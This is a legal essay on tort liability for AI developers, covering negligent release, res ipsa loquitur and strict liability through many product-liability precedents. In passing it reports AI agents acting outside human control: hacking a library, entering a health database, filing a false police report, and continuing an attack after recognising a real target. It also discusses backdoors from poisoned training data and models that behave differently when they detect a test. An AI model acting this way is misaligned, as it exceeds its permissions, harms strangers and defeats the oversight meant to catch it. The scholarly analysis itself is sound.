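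In England, the term might help the developer show that it expected an intermediate examination, but it would be weak evidence if the developer had withheld the access needed to find the defect. A deployer would benefit more from a right to see test results, notice before the developer changes the model, and permission for an independent expert to inspect the weights. Small deployers may lack the bargaining power to get these terms.

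A contract can also require more than reasonable care. The shop that sold Grant his underpants was liable for breach of conditions that sales law implied into the contract, even though nobody could have seen the chemical. A hospital could ask its software supplier for an express promise that the tool will not omit allergies, whatever the cause. The supplier would then have reason to seek a similar promise from the developer.

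Shared test results would spare deployers from repeating tests they may do badly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) argues that regulators should require information to flow along the chain. Participants in a workshop on AI procurement, reported by Wired-Gov in 2026, favoured certifying individual products rather than the organisations that make them.

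A certificate helps only with defects that someone tested for. Peerless had guaranteed that its bottles would withstand ninety pounds of pressure per square inch, and Minck filled them to thirty-five, but the guarantee did not cover what happened when a striated bottle got cold. Similarly, a developer's report that its model will not help build weapons is not evidence of whether the model omits allergies. A deployer needs to know which tests the developer ran, on which version, and what those tests could have missed.

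Publishing a model's weights gives deployers and independent researchers the access they need to inspect it, but not the skill or a reason to do so. Each deployer may assume that someone else has already looked. Under *Smith*, that assumption would be relevant evidence but not an excuse, and the developer could not rely on the public to do its inspecting either.

A developer might warn that nobody has tested the model for medical use. It could cite *Loop v. Litchfield*, a New York case that Cardozo discussed, in which the maker of a small wheel for a circular saw pointed out a defect to the buyer. The buyer wanted something cheap and accepted the risk, and the maker was not liable to a person who later leased the machine. A clear warning could similarly help a developer when a deployer ignores a known weakness. But a developer that has not found a backdoor cannot point it out to the deployer,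 as the maker in *Loop* did with the defect in the wheel.

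## Can it be negligent to release a model that cannot be adequately inspected?

A developer can't warn anyone about a defect it hasn't found, but it may know that its tests are too weak to rule one out. If it releases the model anyway and someone gets hurt, the victim might argue that the release itself was negligent. The victim would then not have to identify a test that the developer failed to run.

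Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan disagree about whether releasing a model that cannot be adequately inspected can be negligent. In a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, Weil thinks negligence has "no purchase" on injuries that result from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", because a court cannot identify any reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan, who quotes the manuscript, replies that a developer can be careless simply by releasing a model that still poses a substantial risk after all reasonable testing and safeguards.

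### Levels of care and levels of activity

Economists who study liability distinguish how carefully people do something (their level of care) from how much they do it, if at all (their level of activity). Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is slightly prettier. He may drive carefully, but the extra miles put pedestrians at greater risk for very little gain. Few judges would let a jury find him negligent for his choice of route. If he had to pay for every accident regardless of fault, he would take the long route only when the view was worth more to him than the added danger to others.

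Weil uses a similar example in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would ask whether the developer had used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system given how little anyone knows about making it safe.

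Ramakrishnan thinks the decision to release a model can be described either as releasing too many models or as releasing this one carelessly, and he finds the second description more natural. He seems to be right when the developer could have released the same model more cautiously, for example by letting outsiders test it for another three months. Saying that a company should not develop foundation models at all is much more like telling the driver to stay off the road.

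He also argues that the outcome of the case does not depend on the label. Courts can find people negligent for doing something that poses an unreasonable risk to others no matter how carefully they do it. If the case reaches a jury, the jurors will probably hear nothing about levels of activity. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

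### The diet pill and the cricket ground

Ramakrishnan's main American authority is *Lance v. Wyeth* (Saylor, 2014), a decision of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court. Catherine Lance took the diet pill Redux for several months in 1997. In 2004 she learned that she had pulmonary hypertension, the lung disease in *Zuchowicz*, and she died within a month. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Redux, and the packaging carried a prominent warning about the disease. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that patients could therefore sue only if the drug was impure or the warning was inadequate. Lance's mother, who did not challenge the warning, argued that no warning would have been enough because Wyeth should never have sold the drug.

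The court let her claim proceed by a vote of four to two. Justice Saylor described the manufacturer's duty as a continuum. A manufacturer may have to warn of a danger, then strengthen the warning, and finally keep the product off the market once it knows or should know that nobody should use it. He did not require proof that Wyeth could have made a safer version of Redux. The two dissenters thought the court was inventing a new kind of claim against drug companies.

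This answers Weil's point about precautions, since the precaution here was to stop selling the drug. But *Lance* offers limited support for a claim against an AI developer. Saylor had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, so he never found that Wyeth had been negligent. He also described the duty as involving a drug "too harmful to be used by anyone", which hardly describes a model that most of its users find helpful. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2014) points out that the court declined to consider a drug that was still approved and still prescribed by doctors. A popular AI model would be more like that drug, although its developer would have no FDA approval to rely on.

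Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. The patient who takes a drug gets its benefits and its side effects, so it makes sense to keep selling a drug that is good for some patients. An AI agent may help its user and injure a stranger who got nothing from it and never saw a warning. A court should be able to ask whether the danger to strangers was reasonable even if the agent is useful to some people.

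Ramakrishnan's English authority, *Bolton v Stone* (Porter, Normand and colleagues, 1951), did involve a stranger. A batsman at Cheetham Cricket Club hit a ball out of the ground, and it struck a woman on the road about a hundred yards away. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Bolton v. Stone*, people had played cricket there for about ninety years, and balls had reached the road about six times in more than thirty years. The House of Lords held that the club was not liable because the risk was so small. But Lord Reid added that if a club cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, cricket "should not be played there at all".

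Lord Reid also thought that courts should ignore how difficult it would be to reduce the risk, according to a Casebriefs summary. Hand's formula, by contrast, always counts the burden of a precaution. Lord Reid's approach would greatly help a plaintiff suing an AI developer, because the developer could not excuse a substantial risk by showing that science offered no way to reduce it.

But the club won, so this was an aside, and a plaintiff would still have to show that the risk was substantial. Six balls in thirty years is a very low rate, whereas even a one-in-a-million failure can happen dozens of times a day in a popular model. If a few of those failures could kill someone, the comparison with cricket favours the plaintiff.

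### Could a judge refuse to consider the argument?

The best authority for Weil is a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which Ramakrishnan also cites. Under that comment, a court faced with the argument that simply making a product can be careless may weigh the wider social concerns and rule that the manufacturer owed no duty, which keeps the question from the jury. Judges may do this because they think the question is beyond a court's competence, or because they defer to the legislature or to ordinary social norms.

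Ramakrishnan doubts that many judges would refuse to question a company's decision to release an AI model. People accept the ordinary risks of driving, but he sees no similar norm that lets a company release a potentially dangerous model because its failures are hard to predict. His examples are a chatbot that encourages a child to kill himself and a model that steals someone's property. It is hard to imagine a judge dismissing the first case. A very useful model that causes a rare accident would be a harder test of his view. Norms can also change, and if people come to accept the risks of AI as they accept those of driving, judges may become less willing to question a decision to release a model.

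A plaintiff can make a no-duty ruling less likely by challenging a single decision, for example by arguing that the company should have kept the model from the public for another three months. If the plaintiff argues instead that the company should not make foundation models, the court has to judge an industry, and some courts have already refused to do that in cases against gun makers.

Other lawyers are divided too. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) favours strict liability, partly because negligence might force juries to make sense of cutting-edge research. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger from AI agents. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would apply different rules to different uses of AI and different harms.

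### Has any developer said that its model was impossible to predict?

Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in *Raine*. He thinks the first defence would be unwise. A developer that says it had no way to reduce a serious danger comes close to admitting that it knew of the danger and went ahead, which invites punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish).

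His finding appears to hold as of early December 2026. The nearest thing to an exception is OpenAI's argument about the gunman's plans in the Florida State University suit, which Law360 reports. But that argument is about an unpredictable user, and OpenAI could make it even if its model behaved exactly as expected.

Two suits filed in November may test this question. In one, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI models acting without human control tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

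California sued OpenAI four days later over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI was well aware that its models "do not behave predictably". California is therefore using the models' unpredictability as evidence against the company. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI first responded that it had improved safety since the summer. Neither suit will directly settle whether a release can be negligent. Both rely on unfair-competition law, to which California adds nuisance law, and California's complaint is about how OpenAI tested its models internally.

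Developers have not yet raised such a defence, but this is fairly weak evidence that it would fail, because only a few cases have got far enough for developers to answer in detail. A developer can also make much the same point more attractively by saying that it ran the best available tests and the model passed them.

### What would the plaintiff have to prove?

A plaintiff who challenges the release itself still has to prove that it was careless. This first requires evidence that the developer knew, or should have known, of the general kind of danger. Published experiments or earlier accidents could show this even if nobody had seen the particular defect. If nobody had reason to suspect that kind of danger, as with the lid in *Doughty*, the claim fails, and Weil is right that negligence law gives the victim no remedy.

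The plaintiff must also show that a substantial risk remained after the developer's tests. Evidence that the model had detected that it was being tested, or that an outside evaluator had declined to assess it for that reason, would be better than evidence that the tests were imperfect. All tests are imperfect, so proving that alone would not be enough.

A plaintiff who claims that the release itself was negligent must identify a safer choice that a reasonable developer would have made, such as delaying the release, limiting access or not releasing the model. For example, Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic delayed the public release of a powerful model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability.

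Made-up figures show how a court could compare these choices. Suppose that after every worthwhile test, a model still has a 0.36% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $180 million. Giving the model only to trusted users for the first six months would halve the risk, reducing the expected loss by $90 million, but would cost the developer $30 million in profit. If the public would also lose $20 million in benefits, the total cost of the delay is $50 million, which is less than $90 million, so releasing the model to everyone at once is negligent. If the public would instead lose $100 million, the total is $130 million, and immediate release is reasonable. The victims of a disaster would then recover nothing on this theory, even though the developer knew about the risk.

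Causation is easiest to show if a careful developer would never have released the model, because the injury would not have happened. If a careful developer would only have delayed the release, the defendant can argue that the defect would still have gone unnoticed and caused the same harm later.

### Who should pay for benefits to other people?

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it can take account of benefits that the developer is not paid for. Anthropic said in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Fixing such flaws protects people who have never used the model. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm without crediting it for these benefits. In the example where waiting costs the public $100 million, immediate release would add $90 million to the developer's expected damages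 and only $30 million to its profit. The developer would therefore wait, even though immediate release would leave society $40 million better off.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that governments should reward these benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, because letting developers impose their risks on other people is a badly targeted subsidy. Direct rewards seem fairer to the victims, who would otherwise help pay for everyone else's secure software. But a court cannot create a grant programme, and until a legislature does, strict liability might delay some releases that would do more good than harm.

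Benefits to others are also a weaker excuse for immediate release when a developer can provide most of them more safely. For example, if a model finds security flaws, the developer can first give it to the companies that maintain the affected software, so that they can fix many of the flaws before criminals get the model. A developer that cites benefits to the public should have to show that those benefits depended on releasing the model to everyone at once.

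The two scholars also disagree about disasters too large for any developer to pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage if the developer chose the safer way and $5 trillion if it chose the more profitable way. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer way. Under negligence, the safer choice might convince a jury that the company had been careful, and the company would then avoid bankruptcy.

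Weil would deal with such risks through compulsory insurance and punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose an AI system tricks 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss was $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. Weil accepts that courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so this would require a change in the law. His proposal has the advantage of applying before the catastrophe. Ramakrishnan's argument relies on a company expecting a court to examine its conduct afterward, and Weil points out that a large enough disaster could leave no working legal system.

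### Does liability reward developers for not looking?

A developer may prefer not to know about a danger if that knowledge can make a release negligent. Ramakrishnan explains that test records can help a plaintiff prove that a product causes harm, and can expose the company to punitive damages by showing that it knew of the danger. The problem is familiar from lawsuits over toxic chemicals. He cites Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), on the bad incentives that causation rules create, and an article by Margaret Berger on why a company may decide that it is not in its "best interest to test and disclose". Regulators can counter this incentive by requiring car and chemical manufacturers to test or report on their products. American AI developers face much weaker rules, since even California's SB 53 lets them choose most of their own tests.

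Weil thinks strict liability would encourage developers to look for new safety practices because they would have to pay for every injury their models cause. Negligence, in his view, requires only well-established practices. His argument is persuasive when victims can easily prove which model hurt them. If this is hard to prove, Ramakrishnan argues, strict liability could make matters worse, because evidence that a model caused an injury would cost its developer even more.

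He gives the example of a developer choosing between publishing a model's weights and offering the model only through an online service. The service can record who used the model and for what. If a criminal uses published weights in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. Both liability rules therefore give the developer a reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier choice. Under negligence, though, a jury may hold that choice against a developer that had no good reason for making it.

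Allowing claims that the release itself was negligent could make developers less candid, because a developer that admits in its system card that its tests were weak helps the plaintiff prove it knew. But such claims would also make it riskier to skip the tests, because a developer that has hardly examined its model cannot credibly tell a jury that the remaining risk was small. And if a careful developer would not have released the model without the missing tests, the plaintiff does not have to prove what they would have found.

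A developer would still benefit from ignorance when only it could discover that a kind of danger existed. If it never looked, the plaintiff may have no evidence that the danger was foreseeable. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could supply that evidence, if the developer cannot stop them from publishing it.

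## Can the harmful behaviour itself serve as proof of negligence?

An injured person who has no test records and no witness from inside the company can sometimes prove negligence from what the model did. Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from an accident that would rarely happen without it. The plaintiff does not have to identify the careless act.

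In *Scott v The London and St Katherine Docks Co* (1865), bags of sugar fell from a warehouse onto a customs officer. Chief Justice Erle held that an accident is evidence of carelessness, "in the absence of explanation by the defendants", if the defendant manages the thing that caused it and such accidents do not ordinarily happen when those in charge take proper care.

American courts use two versions of this doctrine, res ipsa loquitur. The older one requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, and that the accident would not ordinarily happen without negligence. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* drops the control requirement and requires instead that the accident be of a type that ordinarily results from the negligence of a class of people to which the defendant belongs. Ramakrishnan thinks the older version is of little use for foundation models, because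 control does little to distinguish careless developers from careful ones. A company that runs its model online controls the model whether or not the company was careful.

### The milk bottle and the Coca-Cola bottle

Two accidents with glass bottles show what the inference depends on. In *Honea v. City Dairy, Inc.* (1943), a milk bottle broke in Eldora Honea's hand as she carried it from the dairy back to her school. The California Supreme Court accepted that the bottle was defective when the dairy supplied it, but refused to infer that the dairy had been careless. A bottler was not responsible for flaws that no "reasonable, practicable inspection" could find, and Honea had offered no evidence that a feasible inspection would have found this one. The school janitor had kept the broken glass, but nobody had examined it.

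Justice Carter dissented. He thought the dairy should have to prove that a reasonable inspection would have missed the flaw, because the dairy, unlike the girl, knew how it inspected its bottles.

Eleven months later, the same court decided *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944) the other way. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles from a case to a refrigerator when the fourth exploded in her hand, leaving a five-inch cut that severed blood vessels, nerves and muscles. The bottles had stood in the restaurant for at least 36 hours. Another employee threw the pieces away, so no expert could examine them. One of the company's drivers had seen other bottles explode but did not know why. Escola told the trial court that she could not show any specific act of negligence and was relying entirely on res ipsa loquitur. Workers' compensation had paid her $42.60. The jury awarded her $2,900,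 according to a history of the case, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*.

Chief Justice Gibson upheld the award. The company no longer had the bottle when it exploded, but he thought its control of the filling and inspection was enough, as long as the evidence suggested that nobody had damaged the bottle since. The cause was either too much gas or flawed glass. Bottlers ordinarily overfill bottles only when they are careless, and a careful bottler would notice a visible flaw. Gibson called an invisible flaw a "difficult problem" because a reasonable inspection might not have found it.

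He solved this problem with evidence that Honea had lacked. An engineer from the glassmaker testified that the company took one bottle in about 600 and held it at 450 pounds of pressure per square inch for a minute. A full Coca-Cola bottle normally holds less than 50. The samples also went through a test of sudden temperature changes. The engineer called these tests "pretty near" infallible, and Gibson concluded that new bottles were unlikely to reach the bottler with hidden flaws. The bottler also refilled used bottles without repeating the tests. If hidden flaws developed in those, Gibson wrote, the bottler had to test for them, and if testing was commercially impracticable, it should not reuse the bottles. (This is close to the argument that releasing an untestable model can be negligent.)

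Gibson probably gave too much weight to the engineer's evidence. Testing one bottle in 600 can reveal a bad batch, but it will usually miss a flaw in a single bottle. Testing one copy of an AI model, by contrast, covers every copy, but only for the inputs the testers try. A court following *Escola* would need to know how often a test catches the kind of failure that hurt the plaintiff, rather than how good the test is in general.

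The California Supreme Court kept to this approach in *Gordon v. Aztec Brewing Co.* (1949), where it allowed an inference of negligence after a witness described three ordinary tests that would reveal every defect in a bottle. The brewer had used none of them, although its bottles were known to explode. In *Simmons v. Rhodes & Jamieson* (1956), a claim over caustic cement, the court refused the inference because there was no evidence of a feasible way to discover the danger. The doctrine was meant to help people who cannot say what the manufacturer did wrong, but it still required evidence that a suitable test existed.

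Justice Traynor, who had joined the majority against Eldora Honea, agreed with the result in *Escola* but thought the California Supreme Court should stop requiring negligence. He reasoned that an injured person usually cannot refute a manufacturer's evidence of care or trace the cause of a defect, because she does not know the manufacturing process as well as the manufacturer does. The bottler had presented evidence that it checked the pressure and looked for flaws at several stages, and Gibson had left the jury free to reject it. Traynor thought that letting juries reject such evidence, however strong, would impose "what is in reality liability without negligence", and he preferred to impose strict liability openly.

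### A malfunction doctrine for AI

Product liability law has a similar rule for proving defects. Under section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a jury may infer that a product was defective when sold, without proof of a specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. For example, if a new toaster bursts into flames during its first use, and the owner was using it properly, the owner does not have to prove which part was faulty.

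Ramakrishnan wants courts to bring this malfunction doctrine into negligence. If a plaintiff proved that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, the question of breach would go to the jury, which could find for her without further evidence. She would still have to prove that the behaviour caused her injury.

He offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together:

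- The model behaves much as a human agent would, in a way that would be a seriously harmful crime or intentional tort if a person did it.
- The model violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or by other people.

In Ramakrishnan's view, a chatbot meets both definitions if it encourages a user to kill himself, or if it confirms a user's delusion that his family is plotting to murder him and the user then kills someone. The first definition is harder to apply when a crime depends on what the person believed. In the July 2026 incidents, Anthropic had told its models that the systems they were attacking were simulated. A person who honestly believed that might lack the intent that hacking laws require. The model that carried on after recognising that its target was real is a much clearer case.

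Ramakrishnan supports the doctrine mainly because plaintiffs may struggle to find experts. Many of the people who understand these models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them, while outside evaluators depend on the developers for access. A plaintiff with a good case might therefore have nobody to explain it to a jury. One objection is that plaintiffs would investigate companies' conduct less if they could win without doing so. He replies that it is unfair to make someone with a strong claim pay for an investigation that benefits the public, and that plaintiffs would still investigate in the hope of winning punitive damages.

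These are good reasons to help plaintiffs, but negligence requires more proof than section 3 does. The toaster's owner only has to show that the toaster was defective, because a manufacturer is strictly liable for a badly made product. For a negligence claim to succeed, the jury must also infer that carelessness caused the defect. A backdoor proves that a model was defective, but it doesn't prove that the developer was careless.

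*Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) made a similar proposal for self-driving cars and drones. Casey thought it would be simpler to "let the robot speak for itself", though other scholars expected such machines to cause serious trouble for negligence law. The argument is easier to accept for cars than for foundation models, because jurors know from experience that careful drivers do not run red lights, but few people know how often a carefully tested model goes wrong. In *Honea*, the California Supreme Court would not assume that flaws in glass usually come from a bottler's negligence, because this was not common knowledge. The court quoted an older case about a burst flywheel, in which even experts' experience was not uniform enough to support a presumption of negligence.

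### Who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced?

Ramakrishnan's basic proposal is a permissive inference, which lets the jury find negligence but does not require it to. He also considers a stronger rule that would shift the burden of persuasion, so that the jury would have to find for the plaintiff unless the developer proved that it had probably taken reasonable care.

Suppose the experts disagree about whether careful testing would have found the defect, and the jury thinks each side is equally likely to be right. The developer wins under a permissive inference, but the plaintiff wins if the burden of proof has shifted. Shifting the burden would therefore make developers pay for many defects when nobody can establish whether they were discoverable. Justice Carter would have accepted that result in *Honea*, and it has some appeal where the developer has the model, the records and most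 of the experts. But it would also make a careful developer liable when the science can't settle the question.

California, where *Raine* is pending, uses a rule between these two. A defendant that offers no evidence of care is presumed negligent. If it offers some, the jury decides whether to infer negligence, and the plaintiff still has the burden of persuasion.

### What if careful developers have the same accident?

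In *Zentz v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1952), the California Supreme Court repeated that res ipsa loquitur applies only if the defendant's negligence more likely than not caused the accident. Whether negligence was the likely cause depends on how many such accidents careful testing would prevent.

Imagine 1,000 developers, of whom 200 are careless. Each careless developer has a 10% chance of a certain kind of accident, so they have 20 accidents between them. If careful testing prevents nine in ten of these accidents, the 800 careful developers have eight. Carelessness then causes 18 of the 28 accidents, or 64%, and inferring negligence from an accident is sound. If careful testing prevents only one accident in ten, the careful developers have 72, and carelessness causes two of the 92 accidents, or about 2%. If testing never finds the defect, an accident is no evidence that the developer tested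 carelessly.

Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction is strong, though not conclusive, evidence of negligence. He reasons that the developer probably either left out a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway, but it may have taken every sensible precaution and still missed the problem. Shocking behaviour helps the plaintiff mainly because developers should look hardest for the worst behaviour. Even if the developer was careful, a popular model will fail in rare ways every day, and some of those failures may be appalling. A long series of bad responses to one user is better evidence than a single one.

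The malfunction doctrine would still let the plaintiff reach the jury in many of these cases. A judge may not know whether the defect was discoverable until both sides have presented their evidence, and by then the jury has heard what the model did. Traynor's criticism applies here too. If juries rarely believe developers' evidence of care, the rule will work much like strict liability.

### What must the developer show in reply?

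The House of Lords considered a hidden defect in *Henderson v Henry E Jenkins and Sons* (1969). A lorry's brakes failed on a hill when a corroded brake-fluid pipe burst, and the lorry killed a man. According to Lloyd's Law Reports' *Henderson v. Henry E. Jenkins & Sons and Evans* (1969), the corrosion was not visible with the pipe in place, and there was evidence that the owners had maintained the lorry regularly. Neither the manufacturer nor the government recommended removing the pipe to inspect it.

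The man's widow still won, by three votes to two. The owners had shown that they followed ordinary practice, but not that it was enough for this lorry. The lorry might have carried something corrosive, which would have called for a closer inspection, and the owners were the ones who knew its history.

Lord Pearson explained in *Henderson* that "the formal burden of proof does not shift", so the plaintiff has to prove negligence throughout the trial. But if the facts support an inference of negligence, she wins unless the defendant gives an adequate answer. The Supreme Court of Ireland reached a similar outcome in *Merriman v Greenhills Foods Ltd* (1996). A lorry swerved into a ditch after a spring broke, and the injured driver won his appeal because his employer had not shown that it maintained the vehicle properly.

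An AI developer in the owners' position would need to list the standard tests it ran and show that nothing in the model's history called for more. The relevant records would cover the sources of the training data, any strange results during training and complaints about earlier versions. A developer that withholds these records would probably lose the case.

The right outcome is less clear when a developer discloses everything and still cannot explain the behaviour. In *Moore v R Fox and Sons* (1956), the English Court of Appeal applied res ipsa loquitur to an explosion that injured a workman, because nobody had offered an explanation. Developers often cannot say why a model did something, so courts that required a full explanation would find careful developers negligent merely because the technology is opaque. Good evidence of careful training, testing and monitoring should be enough to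 rebut the inference of negligence.

### Backdoors, emergent behaviour and missed capabilities

A hospital model that leaves out a patient's allergy because of a backdoor has violated a clear safety expectation, so it has malfunctioned in Ramakrishnan's sense. If a fixed phrase triggers the backdoor and the model is fairly small, the patient can use the public scanner's results much as Escola used the glassmaker's tests. The scanner catches most such backdoors, which supports an inference that a developer who released a model with one after the scanner became available had not checked it properly. If scanners usually miss that kind of trigger, the patient is in the same position as Eldora Honea.

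The patient may also have to show that nobody planted the backdoor after release. In *Trust v. Arden Farms Co.* (1958), a milk bottle broke three days after delivery, and Ruth Trust lost partly because she had not shown that her three children hadn't damaged it. The same doubt arises if a deployer fine-tuned the model, but the original weights may still be available to test, whereas nobody could test Trust's bottle as delivered.

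The inference of negligence from emergent behaviour is strongest when the failure is common and testers know to look for it. If a developer fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice in 2026 and the model then generated encouragement to self-harm in unrelated conversations, a jury could reasonably infer that the developer had barely tested it, because a few suitable questions would probably have exposed the problem. The inference is much weaker if the failure is one in a million or disappears when the model detects a test. In those cases, the plaintiff would do better to argue that the developer knew its tests were unreliable and should not have released the model.

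Harmful behaviour is weakest as proof of negligence when it comes from a capability the developer missed. If a criminal uses a model to break into a company's network, the model may have done what its user asked, and the break-in shows only that it had the ability. A careful developer could have missed that ability. Even if courts treated the model's help with a crime as a malfunction, the victim would still need evidence that careful testing at release would probably have found the ability, or that a careful developer would have had safeguards that stopped this attack.

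## Does strict liability cover defects that nobody could have found?

Strict liability can make a company pay for a defect that no test would have revealed, but in American product law this mostly happens with manufacturing defects, where a product differs from what its maker intended. A claim about a product's design or warnings usually requires a danger that the maker could have foreseen. Whether the victim of an undiscoverable AI defect wins may therefore depend on how the court classifies the defect.

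### From careless makers to defective products

William Greenman was turning a piece of wood on a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him, when the wood flew out and struck his forehead. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, Justice Traynor (1963) upheld the award for the California Supreme Court and adopted the rule he had proposed in *Escola*. Under that rule, a manufacturer is strictly liable if it markets an article knowing that people will use it "without inspection for defects" and a defect then injures someone.

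Cardozo had also asked whether people would use the product without testing it again, but to decide whether the maker had to take care. Traynor used the answer to decide who had to pay, regardless of what an inspection would have found. He wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of defects because the people injured are "powerless to protect themselves". But the Shopsmith, like MacPherson's wheel, had a fault that its maker could probably have found. Greenman's experts testified that the machine's screws were inadequate and that better fastenings existed, so Traynor did not have to consider a defect that nobody could have discovered.

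Two years later the American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, published section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under that section, a business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care". Most states adopted some version of this rule, but the section did not define the different ways in which a product can be defective. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) did:

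- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. The seller is liable even if it took all possible care.
- A design defect exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

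Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes the 1998 test for design defects as more like negligence than strict liability. The plaintiff must identify a better design, much as a negligence plaintiff must identify a missing precaution. But the better design does not have to reveal the defect. Making the home agent ask before turning on the stove would be enough.

Some states are stricter. In California, where the families are suing OpenAI, a plaintiff can also prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, regardless of what the developer could have discovered. Ramakrishnan calls this test arguably the only truly strict form of liability for design, though he adds that plaintiffs usually win under it in cases where a jury could have inferred negligence anyway. The California Supreme Court has also confined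 the test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors know that a chatbot should not encourage a child to kill himself, but they have no everyday experience of how well a model should resist being used to attack a power company.

### Which type of defect is a backdoor?

There is a good argument that a backdoor an attacker planted through poisoned training data is a manufacturing defect, because the developer meant to train a clean model and got a contaminated one. Ramakrishnan quotes an account of self-driving cars in which contaminated materials can cause a manufacturing defect, and poisoned documents are a kind of contaminated material. If the court accepts this argument, the patient whose allergies disappeared from the hospital summary would not have to prove that any scanner would have found the backdoor.

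Ramakrishnan doubts that a model's harmful behaviour would usually qualify as a manufacturing defect. Lawyers generally use that term for a flaw in one particular item, like MacPherson's wheel, and not in a whole product line, whereas a backdoor is present in every copy of the model.

This objection seems weak for backdoors, because contamination can affect many items at once. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories sold polio vaccine that contained live virus. A California jury found the company not negligent, but Cutter still had to pay for breach of warranty, an implied promise that the vaccine was fit for use. The Restatement's definition also depends only on whether the product departed from its intended design, not on how many items did. The developer could reply that it trained on the data it collected, as it intended, but it did not intend to include an attacker's documents, just as Cutter did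 not intend to include live virus.

Emergent behaviour is harder to classify because "intended design" could mean two things. If it means the developer's aim that the model should behave well, every harmful answer departs from it, and the developer is strictly liable for all of them. If it means the chosen data, network and training method, a model that was trained exactly as planned but became malicious has no manufacturing defect. Courts are likely to prefer the second meaning, as they do for other products. A car that rolls over because it is too tall has a design defect, not a manufacturing defect, even though its maker intended it to stay upright. The victim of emergent behaviour would then usually need to show that the risk was foreseeable and that there was a better design.

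A capability that testing missed fits none of the categories well. If a criminal uses a model to break into a network, the model may have worked as designed, and the ability to find security flaws is also useful to defenders. The victim could argue that a better design would have included stronger safeguards, but if careful testing had suggested that the model could not help with such attacks, the developer would deny that the risk was foreseeable. A warning would do little good, since the criminal would ignore it and the victim would never see it.

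### Dangers that were unknown at the time

Courts have disagreed about whether a company must warn of a danger that nobody knew about. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), workers sued asbestos companies, which argued that medical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the danger. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that this was no defence to strict liability. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost among their customers, that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research, and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have known decades earlier.

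The same court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth. It held that a drug company must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, and confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. But the company had to prove what knowledge was available at the time. That burden would help a plaintiff if AI experts were evenly divided on whether anyone could have anticipated the danger.

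Massachusetts made a similar change in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. Its highest court had previously presumed that manufacturers knew of every risk, but it now limited the duty to warn to risks that were reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing could have revealed. The manufacturer still lost because the jury had also found it negligent. Under the new rule, failure-to-warn claims again raise much the same question about inspection that strict liability was supposed to remove. Most American courts now follow a similar rule.

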